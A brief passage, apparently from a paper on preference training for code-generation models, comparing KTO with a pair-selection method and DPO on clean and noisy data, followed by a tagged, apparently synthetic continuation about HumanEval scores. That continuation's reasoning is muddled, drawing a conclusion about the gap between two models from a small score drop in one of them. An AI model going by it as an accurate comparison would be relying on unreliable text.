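| With the selection method | 49.2 | 49.3 |

The two methods performed equally well on the cleaner data, but KTO did worse on the noisier data. Comparing them is similar to comparing relative and absolute labels, although KTO could also use good programs that weren't paired with a rejected one, and the training settings differed.

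In a newer comparison, Zeng and colleagues list a HumanEval score of 79.9% for a 33-billion-parameter model trained with this selection method and DPO. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 90.9% after reinforcement learning with test rewards, down from 91.5% before it. The gap between the two models therefore reflects the starting models and is little evidence of whether DPO or reinforcement learning works better.
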